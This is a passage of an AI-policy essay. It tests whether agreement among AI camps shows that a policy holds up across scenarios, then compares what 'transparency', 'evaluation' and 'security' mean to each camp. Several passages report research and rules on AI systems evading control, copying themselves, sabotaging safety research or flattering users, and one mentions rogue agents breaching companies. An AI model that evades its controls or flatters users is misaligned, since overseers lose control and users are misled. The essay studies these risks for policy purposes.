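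Past shortages were also a poor guide to future ones, so users who judged the system by their own experience could have been badly mistaken. The irrigator with the oldest right had suffered only small, infrequent shortages, but these became larger and more frequent in 80 to 90 percent of simulated futures. The holder of the large right had a worse record but did worse than before in only about half of those futures.

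The study mostly examined how users would fare under the existing system of water rights. It did not compare rival policies or ask users which they would accept. It shows that one set of rules can be robust for some parties and fragile for others, but it cannot show whether a better set would have been robust for everyone.

### What carries over to AI policy

Water users share a way to measure shortage, even though they may disagree about how much is tolerable. State agencies in Colorado have used the same river model since the late 1980s, and it draws on flow records going back to 1909. AI policy has no comparable model or record, and the camps would dispute how such a model should work. A percentage like those from Colorado would therefore mostly reflect the assumptions of the people who built the simulation.

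The Colorado study compared users with different locations and legal rights, so its conflicts are mainly about interests. AI camps also disagree about facts and values, and some would reject the list of outcomes that another camp wants to measure. The lake exercise is closer to this situation, but it has no real parties.

Still, some of the method would work without a simulation. Analysts could assess an AI policy separately for each party, even when several belong to the same camp. If irrigators on the same river differ so much, a start-up and a chip designer that both call for less regulation probably do too. Analysts could also check what happens when one party breaks its promise.

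It may even be possible to combine the two tests formally. *Robust Pathway Analysis of Electricity Investments Under Net-Zero Uncertainties* (2025) looks for investments that do well both across uncertain values, such as fuel prices, and across several objectives. It uses dominance, which rules out an option only if another does at least as well in every respect and better in at least one. This requires no agreement on probabilities or on the relative importance of objectives, but it may rule out few options. In the AI table, the only option it rules out is doing nothing, which T beats in all three scenarios. The choice among T, O, L and V remains open.

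The Lake Superior procedure may be the easiest to borrow. Before discussing any bill, each camp could state which outcomes it would find unacceptable, as the shipping and environmental groups did. These would be hard to state precisely enough to test. Everyone can read a lake level from a gauge, but the camps have not yet agreed on how to define "loss of control" and "unfair treatment".

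## Is agreement across camps evidence that a goal holds up across scenarios?

Agreement across camps can be evidence that a goal holds up across scenarios, but only under strict conditions. Together, the camps' expectations must cover every scenario, and the camps must want the same things and judge the goal honestly and competently. They must also judge it independently, because otherwise four endorsements may provide no more evidence than one.

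### The argument for yes

In this example, three simplified camps accept the scores in the invented payoff table but disagree about how likely each scenario is. The N camp puts 90 percent on slow spread, the R camp puts 90 percent on fast progress with rivalry, and the F camp puts 90 percent on fast progress with hard alignment. Each camp puts 5 percent on each of the other two scenarios, and supports a policy if the policy's expected value under those probabilities is above zero.

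| Policy | N camp | R camp | F camp | Do all three support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: publication duties plus public evaluation capacity | 1.9 | 1.05 | 1.05 | Yes |
| O: support for open-weight models | 4.0 | −1.95 | −7.05 | No |
| L: licences for frontier training | −4.05 | 1.05 | 7.0 | No |
| V: a verified ability to halt training | −0.5 | 2.05 | 5.45 | No |

T is the only one of the four policies that all three camps support, and the only one that helps in every scenario. A camp that is completely certain of N supports a policy only if it helps in N. So if the other two camps are just as certain of R and F, and no fourth scenario is possible, any policy that all three support must help in every scenario. We can conclude this without knowing which camp is right and without a simulation, which AI policy lacks.

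Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that common ground on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs. If the camps' agreement on policy is evidence that a goal holds up across scenarios, it is evidence only because their beliefs differ. If three camps all expected N, their agreement on a bill would not show how it would work in F.

Although agreement across camps can identify a sound goal, disagreement doesn't show that a goal is unsound. The N camp rejects V because it is almost sure that nobody will ever need V, but V has the smallest maximum regret of the four policies. A government that dropped every goal some camp opposed would drop V.

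### How certain are the camps?

Real camps are less certain than the argument requires, and even a camp that puts 90 percent on its own scenario will support a policy that does harm there if the harm is less than one-eighteenth of the combined gain in the other two. V gains 8 points across R and F, so if it lost only 0.4 points in N instead of 1, the N camp would support it too. All the camps would then agree on a policy that does slight harm in one scenario.

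The slack grows quickly as camps become less certain of their own scenarios. If each camp puts 70 percent on its own scenario and 15 percent on each of the others, V has an expected score of 0.5 for the N camp, 2.15 for the R camp and 4.35 for the F camp. All three camps now support V, although it still scores −1 in N.

Forecasters who have written about their uncertainty seem closer to 70 percent confident in their own scenario than to 100 percent. In the joint essay in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* side says only that superintelligence is more likely than not within a decade. When *AI 2027* was published, its three authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031, and within about seven months each had moved his date two to four years later. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong. Forecasters who admit uncertainty are easier to negotiate with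 than those who are certain, and they are probably better at forecasting. But each may accept a policy because of what it would do in someone else's scenario, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the policy would work in their own.

### A scenario nobody expects

Suppose there is a fourth scenario, in which attackers use published evaluation results to find weaknesses in the AI systems that run hospitals and power grids. T scores −4 there. If no camp has thought of this scenario, every camp gives it a probability of zero and the expected values stay at 1.9, 1.05 and 1.05. Every camp still supports T, but T is no longer robust by the no-harm standard.

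Telling the camps about the fourth scenario might not change their minds. If the R and F camps gave it a 10 percent chance and reduced their other probabilities in proportion, T would still be worth about half a point to each of them. They would withdraw their support only if they thought the new scenario was at least 21 percent likely.

Surprises of this kind have already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI companions and "AI psychosis", a harm they attribute partly to chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers. Many people had expected AI to manipulate elections, but in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that this had not happened. They also discuss a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, that tried to predict the world of 2026. They call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but Kokotajlo conceded to one of them that its predictions about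 society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction. The predictions about society matter most for testing a policy, because a policy's effects depend heavily on society.

Asking more camps helps only if they bring new scenarios. David Sacks and many AI ethics advocates both doubt that superintelligence is coming, so support from both may mean that a policy has been checked twice against N and never against F. A camp can also leave its own scenario vague. Narayanan and Kapoor say the *AI 2027* side often presses them to describe 2035 or 2045. They decline because they think such detailed forecasts make sense only for people who already expect superintelligence. That position is defensible, but when they approve of a policy, they haven't checked it against a detailed picture of 2035.

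### Spurious unanimity

So far the three camps have shared one set of scores. If they instead want different things, they can all support a policy because their disagreements cancel out. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, called this spurious unanimity. He was criticizing the Pareto principle, a basic tenet of welfare economics which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too.

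Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and newcomers that their old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The rest love their traditions and expect the bridge to make life a little more convenient without threatening them. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation will pay for it. Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat the unanimous demand as a reason to build it, because the two groups' reasons contradict each other. He leaves open whether the bridge is a good idea.

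*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, though either may back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. At exactly 85 percent, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each man, so both prefer to fight. But a man should fight only if his chance of winning is above five in six, and two opponents can't both have such a chance. An outsider who averaged their beliefs and their values would give each man an even chance of winning, value a win by either man at −2, and call off the duel.

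An AI policy could have the same structure. A bill to create a federal AI agency might win support from safety advocates who expect the agency to be strict, and from accelerationists who expect it to be lenient and to override stricter state laws. Suppose a strict agency is worth 4 to the safety advocates and −4 to the accelerationists, and a lenient one the reverse. If each camp is 80 percent sure of getting the agency it wants, each values the bill at 2.4 and endorses it. Whichever agency they get, one camp will be 4 points worse off than without the bill. The bill has unanimous support but completely fails scenario robustness, because in each scenario it does serious harm by the standards of a camp that supported it.

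Mongin counts unanimity as genuine only when people share their reasons as well as their conclusion. Applied strictly, this standard would also rule out the three camps' support for T, because they share values but disagree about probabilities. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a less strict test, which asks whether everyone would still support the option if they all held the same belief, for at least one such belief. Their example is a computer scientist who thinks her start-up has a 90 percent chance of success and an investor who thinks it has a 30 percent chance but will take the risk for half the profit. The deal makes sense to both under either forecast. The duel fails the test, and so does the federal agency, because no shared estimate of how strict the agency will be makes both camps want it.

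Many agreements that people reach for different reasons would pass. Stix and Maas hoped to unite two groups behind caution about publishing AI research. The groups feared different harms, but both could be right at once.

But passing this test doesn't make a policy scenario-robust. V passes because anyone who thinks F very likely would support it, yet it does harm in N. T meets the much harder no-harm standard. All its scores are positive, so people who accept those scores would support it whatever they believed about the future. This suggests asking each camp whether it would still support a goal if it came to share another camp's forecast, rather than just whether it supports the goal.

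Gilboa and colleagues allow the shared belief to fall outside the range of the parties' actual beliefs. They argue that once we admit each person may be wrong, it is hard to rule out that everyone is wrong.

### Private information

People who share values and report their beliefs honestly can agree and all be wrong, for a reason that an outsider could work out. Mongin shows this with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a black ball will say even, since the other person probably drew black too. Someone who drew a white ball will say odd, since it was probably the only one. If both say odd, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is two, which is even.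 If they had heard each other's answers, both would have changed their minds.

Something similar could happen if two AI companies each discovered half of a method for breaking into a common system. Each half is harmless alone, so both companies might sincerely support a duty to publish such findings, but anyone who knew both halves would object.

The 2004 paper on the duel proposed applying the Pareto principle only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that even this restricted rule can commit society to a choice that everyone would reject after pooling what they know. A joint statement is therefore more reliable if its signatories first exchanged information. But their judgments are then no longer independent, as the discussion of the jury theorem will show.

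### Interest, tactics and error

A camp may endorse a policy that it doesn't think will do good. Mongin notes that a candidate can win every vote because some people vote tactically, even though they prefer a rival, and some may even consider the winner the worst of three. He argues that the result is democratically legitimate but doesn't show that people unanimously prefer the winner. Similarly, agreement across camps can make a policy politically feasible without being evidence that it will work well. When Ted Cruz abandoned the moratorium on state AI laws, his vote helped settle the outcome, but it wasn't evidence that he thought the moratorium was harmful.

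Tactical support often depends on what would happen otherwise. The N camp values V at −0.5 and would normally oppose it, but would endorse it if the camp feared that Congress would otherwise pass L, which it values at −4.05. The F camp prefers L, but would endorse V if it thought L had no chance. V could then receive three sincere-sounding endorsements even if no one in the N camp believed that it helps in N.

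Money can have the same effect. Suppose that T scored −2 in R instead of 1, and that a company in the R camp expected to earn the equivalent of 3 points by selling evaluation services. The company would value T at −1.65 without that income and at 1.35 with it. Its endorsement would hide the harm in R, the one scenario it was supposed to check. A company's support for a rule is more convincing when the rule will clearly cost it money, although the company may still benefit if its competitors would lose more.

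Honest camps can also be wrong about a policy's effects. T scores 1 or more in every scenario only if public officials can evaluate models and act on what developers publish. California still has to build much of that capacity. If every camp assumed officials would have it, they would all overrate T, and asking a fifth camp with the same assumption wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### How much is an endorsement worth?

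Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a rough measure. Suppose that 30 percent of proposed goals are scenario-robust. Suppose also that a camp endorses a robust goal with probability 0.9 and any other goal with probability 0.5. These figures are invented, since nobody has compared the camps' past endorsements with how the policies would have performed across scenarios. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a goal is robust divided by the probability that it isn't:

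new odds = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.5) for each independent endorsement

The old odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Each endorsement multiplies them by 1.8, so four multiply them by 1.8⁴, or about 10.5. The new odds are about 4.5, a probability of 0.82.

If 30 of 100 proposals are robust, all four camps would endorse about 20 of those 30 and about 4 of the other 70. About five in six of the unanimously endorsed proposals would therefore be robust, but about 10 robust proposals would lack at least one endorsement.

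Camps are "independent" here if, once we know whether a goal is robust, learning that one camp endorsed it does not change our estimate of whether another will. If the four camps always give the same verdict because they follow the same expert or rely on the same report, the last three endorsements add no evidence. The table also includes an intermediate case, with an even chance that all four follow one leader and an even chance that they judge independently.

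| The four endorsements | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the goal is robust |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.5 | 0.82 |
| Even chance that all follow one leader | 2.8 | 0.54 |
| Fully correlated | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| Given to a vague or costless goal that every camp would support anyway | 1 | 0.30 |

The last row applies to slogans such as "responsible AI", where a camp's support carries no information.

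The result also depends on how readily a camp endorses goals. Stricter camps might endorse robust goals with probability 0.6 and others with probability only 0.2. Four independent endorsements from them would raise the probability that a goal is robust to 0.97. A refusal would matter less. With three endorsements and one refusal, the probability would be 0.85 for the strict camps but only 0.33 for the original ones, because the original camps seldom refuse a robust goal. The N camp refused V, which is robust by the regret criterion, because the camp was nearly certain of its own scenario. If real camps often refuse for such reasons, they are more like the strict camps in this respect, and one refusal shouldn't rule out a goal.

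### What Condorcet's jury theorem adds

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. His proof covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, and voters who are equally competent, vote independently and are each right more than half the time. As more of these voters join, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time with 3 voters and about 98 percent with 101.

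The camps in the Bayesian calculation fall short of this, because they recognise robust goals well but do no better than a coin toss on the others. With any odd number of such camps, a majority would endorse a non-robust goal half the time. One therefore needs unanimity from camps like these, because adding independent camps makes unanimous support for a non-robust goal rarer, but not majority support.

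The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns that people's judgments may not be independent even if they never influence each other, because they can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Jurors vote in secret but hear the same witnesses, so if a convincing witness lies, most of them will be wrong together. Dietrich and List argue in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* that the same is true of many expert panels, because the experts' votes depend on a shared body of evidence and have no separate connection to the facts.

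Once the evidence is held fixed, the jurors' remaining differences may well be independent. But then one can no longer assume that each juror is right more than half the time, because some bodies of evidence mislead nearly everyone. A later version of the theorem allows for this. Under its assumptions, larger groups still do better, but even an enormous group is right only about as often as its evidence points to the right answer. If the public evidence about AI policies misleads people 30 percent of the time and helps them otherwise, consulting an unlimited number of camps would give the right answer at most 70 percent of the time.

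AI camps share a lot of evidence, including the test results and safety reports that AI companies publish about their own models, and they also meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation gives each participant a wider range of sources but makes the participants more alike. So a group that has talked at length may reach a better answer than any member would have alone, but the number of members who endorse that answer matters less. It would therefore be a serious mistake to treat the six people who wrote the joint essay in Asterisk as six independent judges.

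Condorcet's theorem also assumes that everyone is answering the same question. When camps are asked whether they support a bill, one may consider whether it would do good, another whether it is the best deal available, and a third whether opposing it would look bad. Their answers can't be pooled as votes on whether the bill would hold up across scenarios.

### Independent lies

Philosophers of science have long debated the same inference. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins defended studying one phenomenon with several simplified models. He argued that every model contains false assumptions, but if models with different false assumptions give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of them. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, connected this argument to a long tradition of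 using several methods to "triangulate" on a result.

An example from ecology shows the appeal and the weakness of the method. Many models of predators and prey imply that a poison that kills both species will leave more of the prey. The models simplify nature in different ways, for instance by ignoring limits on the prey's food, but all assume that more predators mean fewer prey and that more prey mean more predators. If that assumption were false for some pair of species, all the models could be wrong about that pair.

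Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins in 1993, concluding that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*). Levins replied the same year in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*. Part of the dispute is about what agreement among models guarantees. If at least one of a set of models is true, anything they all imply must also be true, but their agreement guarantees nothing if every model is false. Likewise, when the three simplified camps agree that a policy will help, their agreement is a guarantee only if one of their scenarios is the real one.

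Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, considers the argument that agreement between false models is evidence because it would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. She contrasts models with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show her weight as 300 pounds, she should believe them, because her real weight would explain the matching readings and a shared fault is unlikely. But the truth of a conclusion doesn't cause a model with false assumptions to produce it, so the coincidence remains unexplained even if the conclusion is true. She concludes that in most cases, if not all, the independence of models can't justify treating their agreement as evidence.

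Philosophers disagree about that view. According to a review of the debate by Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen, some accept the method in certain forms and under strict conditions, while others think the supposed independence disappears on closer inspection.

Camps have to reason from assumptions when they predict how a policy would work in a world with superintelligence, because no such world exists for them to observe. They can observe the present, including whether companies obey disclosure rules and whether officials read what companies file, and people who observe these things separately can provide independent evidence. Agreement between camps should therefore count for more when it concerns how a policy operates today than when it concerns a future that none of them has seen. Unfortunately, scenario robustness depends heavily on predictions about that future.

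### Questions to ask about an agreement

Some practical questions help to tell informative agreement from the other kind. Most of them require going back to the camps.

- Did each camp write down its judgement before it heard the others? If they scored the goal privately, discussed it and scored it again, an observer would have both the independent judgements and the better-informed ones.
- How would each camp score the goal in the scenarios it considers unlikely? A safety advocate who supports a federal agency should have to say what happens if the agency turns out lenient.
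- What did the camp give up by agreeing? An endorsement from a company that must now publish something it would rather keep secret is worth more than one from a group that the rule doesn't affect.
- Which similar goals has the camp refused? If nobody can name one, its support is probably automatic.
- What did the camp expect to happen if the goal failed? If the answer is a much stricter law, it may have chosen the lesser evil.
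- Which scenario has none of the signatories examined? Someone outside the agreement will usually have to find it.

The disclosure duty in the Asterisk essay would cost companies something, and its supporters disagree about the long-term future, so they agree on more than a slogan. But they did not judge the duty independently. With the illustrative numbers above, counting the essay as one endorsement raises the probability that the duty is robust from 0.3 to 0.44, and counting it as two, one for each side, raises it to 0.58. The group also included no hawk, so no one from scenario R's own camp checked the duty against that scenario.

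## Do the camps mean the same thing by transparency, evaluation and security?

Disclosure by developers was the only measure on all four lists compared earlier. Hardly anyone in the AI debate objects to "transparency", and "evaluation" and "security" are nearly as popular. But each word covers several policies, which differ in who has to act and who learns the result. Two camps can endorse the same word but want laws with almost nothing in common, so a legislature can satisfy one camp without giving the other anything it wants.

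### Four kinds of transparency

| Kind | Who discloses what | To whom | When | Consequence | Who wants it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | A developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks | Everyone | In advance, with regular reviews | A fine for failing to publish, as in California | Safety advocates |
| Notice to affected people | An employer, lender or public agency explains how it used AI in a decision | The person concerned | At the time of the decision | The person can contest the decision | AI ethics advocates |
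| Confidential report | A developer shares test results and incidents | Security agencies | Before release, or soon after an incident | None while reporting is voluntary | National-security hawks |
| Release of weights or data | A developer hands over the model, or reveals what it learned from | Everyone | At release | Nobody can take the weights back | Developers of open models (weights); ethics researchers (data) |

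The first two kinds barely overlap. If a screening program rejects a family's rental application, a framework on biological weapons won't help them, and the landlord who owes them an explanation has probably never trained a model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar split when they compared research papers. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations of an AI system's output so that people can hold someone accountable after it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. The lack of recourse against automated decisions came up as a concern almost exclusively in the ethics papers.

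Confidential disclosure can leave the public uninformed. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing advanced American models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the framework is voluntary, covers hacking capabilities, and came weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House has not released the text. Without it, outside researchers can't tell what a model has to do to pass. A hawk might still find the secrecy reasonable, since a list of what officials test for could help an adversary.

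Releasing weights is the form of transparency most likely to divide its supporters. Many safety advocates who want published frameworks would oppose a law that forced developers to release their most capable models. In the invented payoff table, such a law would resemble O, support for open-weight models, which helps if AI spreads slowly but does great harm if alignment proves hard. Even people who agree on disclosing training data want it for different purposes. The ethics papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample covered where data came from and whether it included other people's work or abusive material. The safety papers covered what the data enabled a model to do and how much of it the model memorised.

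### Four kinds of evaluation

By evaluation, hawks and safety advocates usually mean tests of whether a model could help someone do serious harm. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, which Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which were generally right about half the time, with the best right about 67 percent of the time. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a dangerous use.

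A chemist who wants help at work and an official who worries about nerve agents would read those scores in opposite ways. The chemist would prefer the model that scores 67 percent and would count a refusal as a fault.

Even "uplift", the technical term for this danger, has more than one meaning. FedScoop defines it as the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows, while Britain's AI Safety Institute compared models with existing tools such as internet search. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find may give a beginner a lot of uplift by the first definition and none by the second.

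Accelerationists have more reason to care about usefulness. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, launched a platform that grades models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A high grade on it is weak evidence that a model is safe or fair.

Ethics advocates want tests for bias. Suppose a hiring program recommends 50 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants. American agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that each group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here that is 40 percent, so the program would fail. If the developer adjusted it to recommend 40 percent of each group, it would pass. But someone who thinks hiring software should ignore race would say the adjustment had introduced a bias.

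A similar suspicion motivates tests for political neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and he named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favour. His administration and the ethics advocates could both support "testing AI for bias", but a change that raised a model's score on one side's test might lower its score on the other's.

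Good evaluation can also conflict with transparency. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a trustworthy test needs questions that are new to the models. Testers could still publish the scores, but a law that required them to publish everything would ruin such tests.

### From safety to security

Security was part of the British AI Safety Institute's work from its founding in November 2023. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early tests: capabilities that criminals or weapon-makers could misuse, effects on society (including biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of control. Hawks, ethics advocates and safety advocates each had their own subject on the list.

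On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

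Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a statement published by UK Parliament as *AI Security Institute* (2025), he claimed that the new name reflected what the team had always prioritised, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan. He added that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through programmes such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes one critic, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society.

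Safety advocates lost much less than ethics advocates did. In the same statement, Kyle acknowledged that risks might come "from the models themselves". The AI Security Institute now lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, and its work on autonomy includes studying whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade control. In spring 2026 it reported on the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and on whether models would sabotage safety research. It still does some work on society, including a paper on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. In Britain, "security" therefore includes rogue AI, while other officials handle discrimination.

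The American change followed on 3 June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that national security had served as a guise for censorship and regulation. The centre stayed within NIST and was to test models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and did not mention discrimination or loss of control. He also wanted it to look for backdoors in rival countries' AI systems, track international competition, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

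Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, said the centre had the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to commercial AI's potential while still evaluating safety. These accounts are compatible because a centre can run many of the same tests for a different purpose.

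By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one.

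CAISI's work has also moved back towards what safety advocates call loss of control, a subject missing from Lutnick's examples. With two security agencies, it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices cover AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls, and one recommended step is to notify the government.

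But the centre is weak. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story, reports that it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also reports that this request has raised concerns about the centre's independence, though others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. In the United States, then, people who asked for government evaluation have some, but those who wanted to read the results mostly can't.

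### Why shared words are still useful

In a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer gave a reason to keep some words that different groups use differently. The museum's director wanted evidence about evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted money. They cooperated without agreeing on a purpose because they shared what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, which each group can use in its own way while still recognising them as the same thing. One was the map of California. The collectors' maps showed trails and campsites and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline of the state.

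Like an incompletely theorized agreement, the term "transparency" can bring people together, even before they have settled on a policy. It achieves less, because the parties to such an agreement have at least chosen a measure.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want ethics and safety researchers to cooperate on "bridging problems", which both fields need to solve even though their aims differ. For example, both worry about benchmarks that mislead because the answers have leaked, and a way to detect leaks would help someone testing for bias as much as someone testing for weapons knowledge. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh contrast this cooperation with "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the two groups attend the same meetings but talk past each other, and sometimes mention each other's concerns only as cover. A coalition whose members use the same word but mean different things by it is closer to compartmentalized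 coexistence.

They also found that the language of the two fields is converging, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may explain part of this by making all scientific prose more alike. Similar vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of similar aims.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, object to some of the vocabulary. They argue that using "safety" to refer only to human extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects. Their *Views on AI Aren’t Binary — They’re Plural (Extended Abstract)* recommends institutions in which separate teams handle separate concerns. The British institute of 2023 was roughly like this. Kyle's change left bias with other teams in his department, which no longer share an institute with the people who test the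 most advanced models.

The museum had an advantage over AI policy because its collectors used a standard format to record where and when they caught each animal. The director could use these records whatever the collectors thought about evolution. The word "transparency" alone doesn't specify what AI developers should report, but they could file incident reports with fixed fields, which each camp could study for its own purposes.

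### Can anyone test a label?

A critic could object to sorting policies by name at all. Letters from employers and reports from developers have effects, but "transparency" has none until someone decides who must disclose what, so it has no score in N (slow spread), R (fast progress with rivalry) or F (fast progress with hard alignment). On this view, the scores for T in the invented table apply only to one imagined law, not to other bills with similar titles.

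The objection is mostly right. One can still test a label in a weaker way, by scoring every version people might enact under it and calling the label robust only if they all pass. "Transparency" fails this test because one version, compulsory weight release, does not pass. A narrower label such as "published safety frameworks" is more likely to pass, since its versions differ less.

Taken to its limit, though, the objection would rule out testing any bill, because legislators always leave some details to regulators and courts. To judge whether a proposal is specific enough, analysts could change one term at a time and check whether any camp would change its answer or any scenario score would change enough to alter the verdict. The drafters have to settle any term that has either effect before anyone counts endorsements, but the other terms can wait.

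### Two versions of "mandatory transparency"

Both of the invented laws below could have that title. Their scores use the same scale as the earlier payoff table, and the camps' reactions are inferred from their stated positions.

| | Version A: notice to individuals | Version B: reports to government |
|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Any employer, lender, landlord or public agency that uses AI in a decision about a person | Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
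| What | That it used AI, the main reasons for the decision and how to request a human review | Results of tests for weapons, hacking and AI research skills, and any incident in which a model evades its controls |
| To whom | The person concerned | A government testing centre, which keeps the reports confidential |
| When | Within 14 days of the decision | 30 days before the company first uses the model, even internally, and within 72 hours of an incident |
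| Consequence | The person can sue for $1,000 and a new decision | A fine of up to $10 million, and no release until the company reports |
| Likely supporters | AI ethics advocates | National-security hawks and safety advocates |
| Likely opponents | Accelerationists | Accelerationists, and ethics advocates who distrust secrecy |
| Score in N | 3 | −1 |
| Score in R | 0 | 2 |
| Score in F | 0 | 3 |

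In N, most harm comes from the people and firms that use AI, so A helps, while B produces paperwork about dangers that do not occur. In R and F, officials need early warning of what the newest models can do, and B gives them that warning but A does not.

A passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test because it does no harm in any scenario, while B fails by one point in N. The regret criterion ranks B above A. If the alternatives are the four original policies, A's largest regret is 8, in F, which is no better than doing nothing. B's largest regret is 6, in N, which is equal to V's and lower than those of the other three original policies. Someone who wants to avoid harm and someone who wants to keep regret small could therefore both call mandatory transparency robust but mean different laws.

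An ethics advocate would dispute A's zeros, because a wrongly rejected tenant still needs an explanation when two countries are racing to build AI. If A scored 1 in both R and F, its largest regret would fall to 7, which is still higher than B's.

Some terms matter far more than others. Changing A's deadline from 14 days to 21 would probably affect neither its support nor its scores. If B required a report 30 days before public release, rather than before internal use, developers would find it easier to accept. But in F the danger may develop inside a company that is automating its own research, so the warning could come too late. If B's score in F fell from 3 to 0, its largest regret would rise to 8, so the drafters would have to settle this term first.

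Like T, B depends on officials who can act on what developers tell them. If the testing centre is as weak as CAISSI, B might score much less than 2 in R and 3 in F.

Camps that find they meant different things by "transparency" could propose both laws. If the laws' effects are additive, A and B together score 2 in N, 2 in R and 3 in F. The pair does no harm in any scenario, and its largest regret is 5, lower than that of either law alone. Supporters would still have to overcome accelerationists' objections to both laws, and ethics advocates would have to accept B's secrecy to get A.

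## Do policies that produce information pass both tests?

An information-generating policy is one that mainly produces knowledge about AI systems, their use or their harms. Examples are incident reporting, evaluations, whistleblower protection and technical experts in government. Such policies seem to suit people who disagree about AI, because people don't need to know which scenario is coming to want to find out. They do well on both tests, but information helps only if someone can act on it, and some camps object to the actions it might lead to.

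### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case for such policies. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to build up, as fast as possible, the ability to regulate well later. Their argument has four assumptions:

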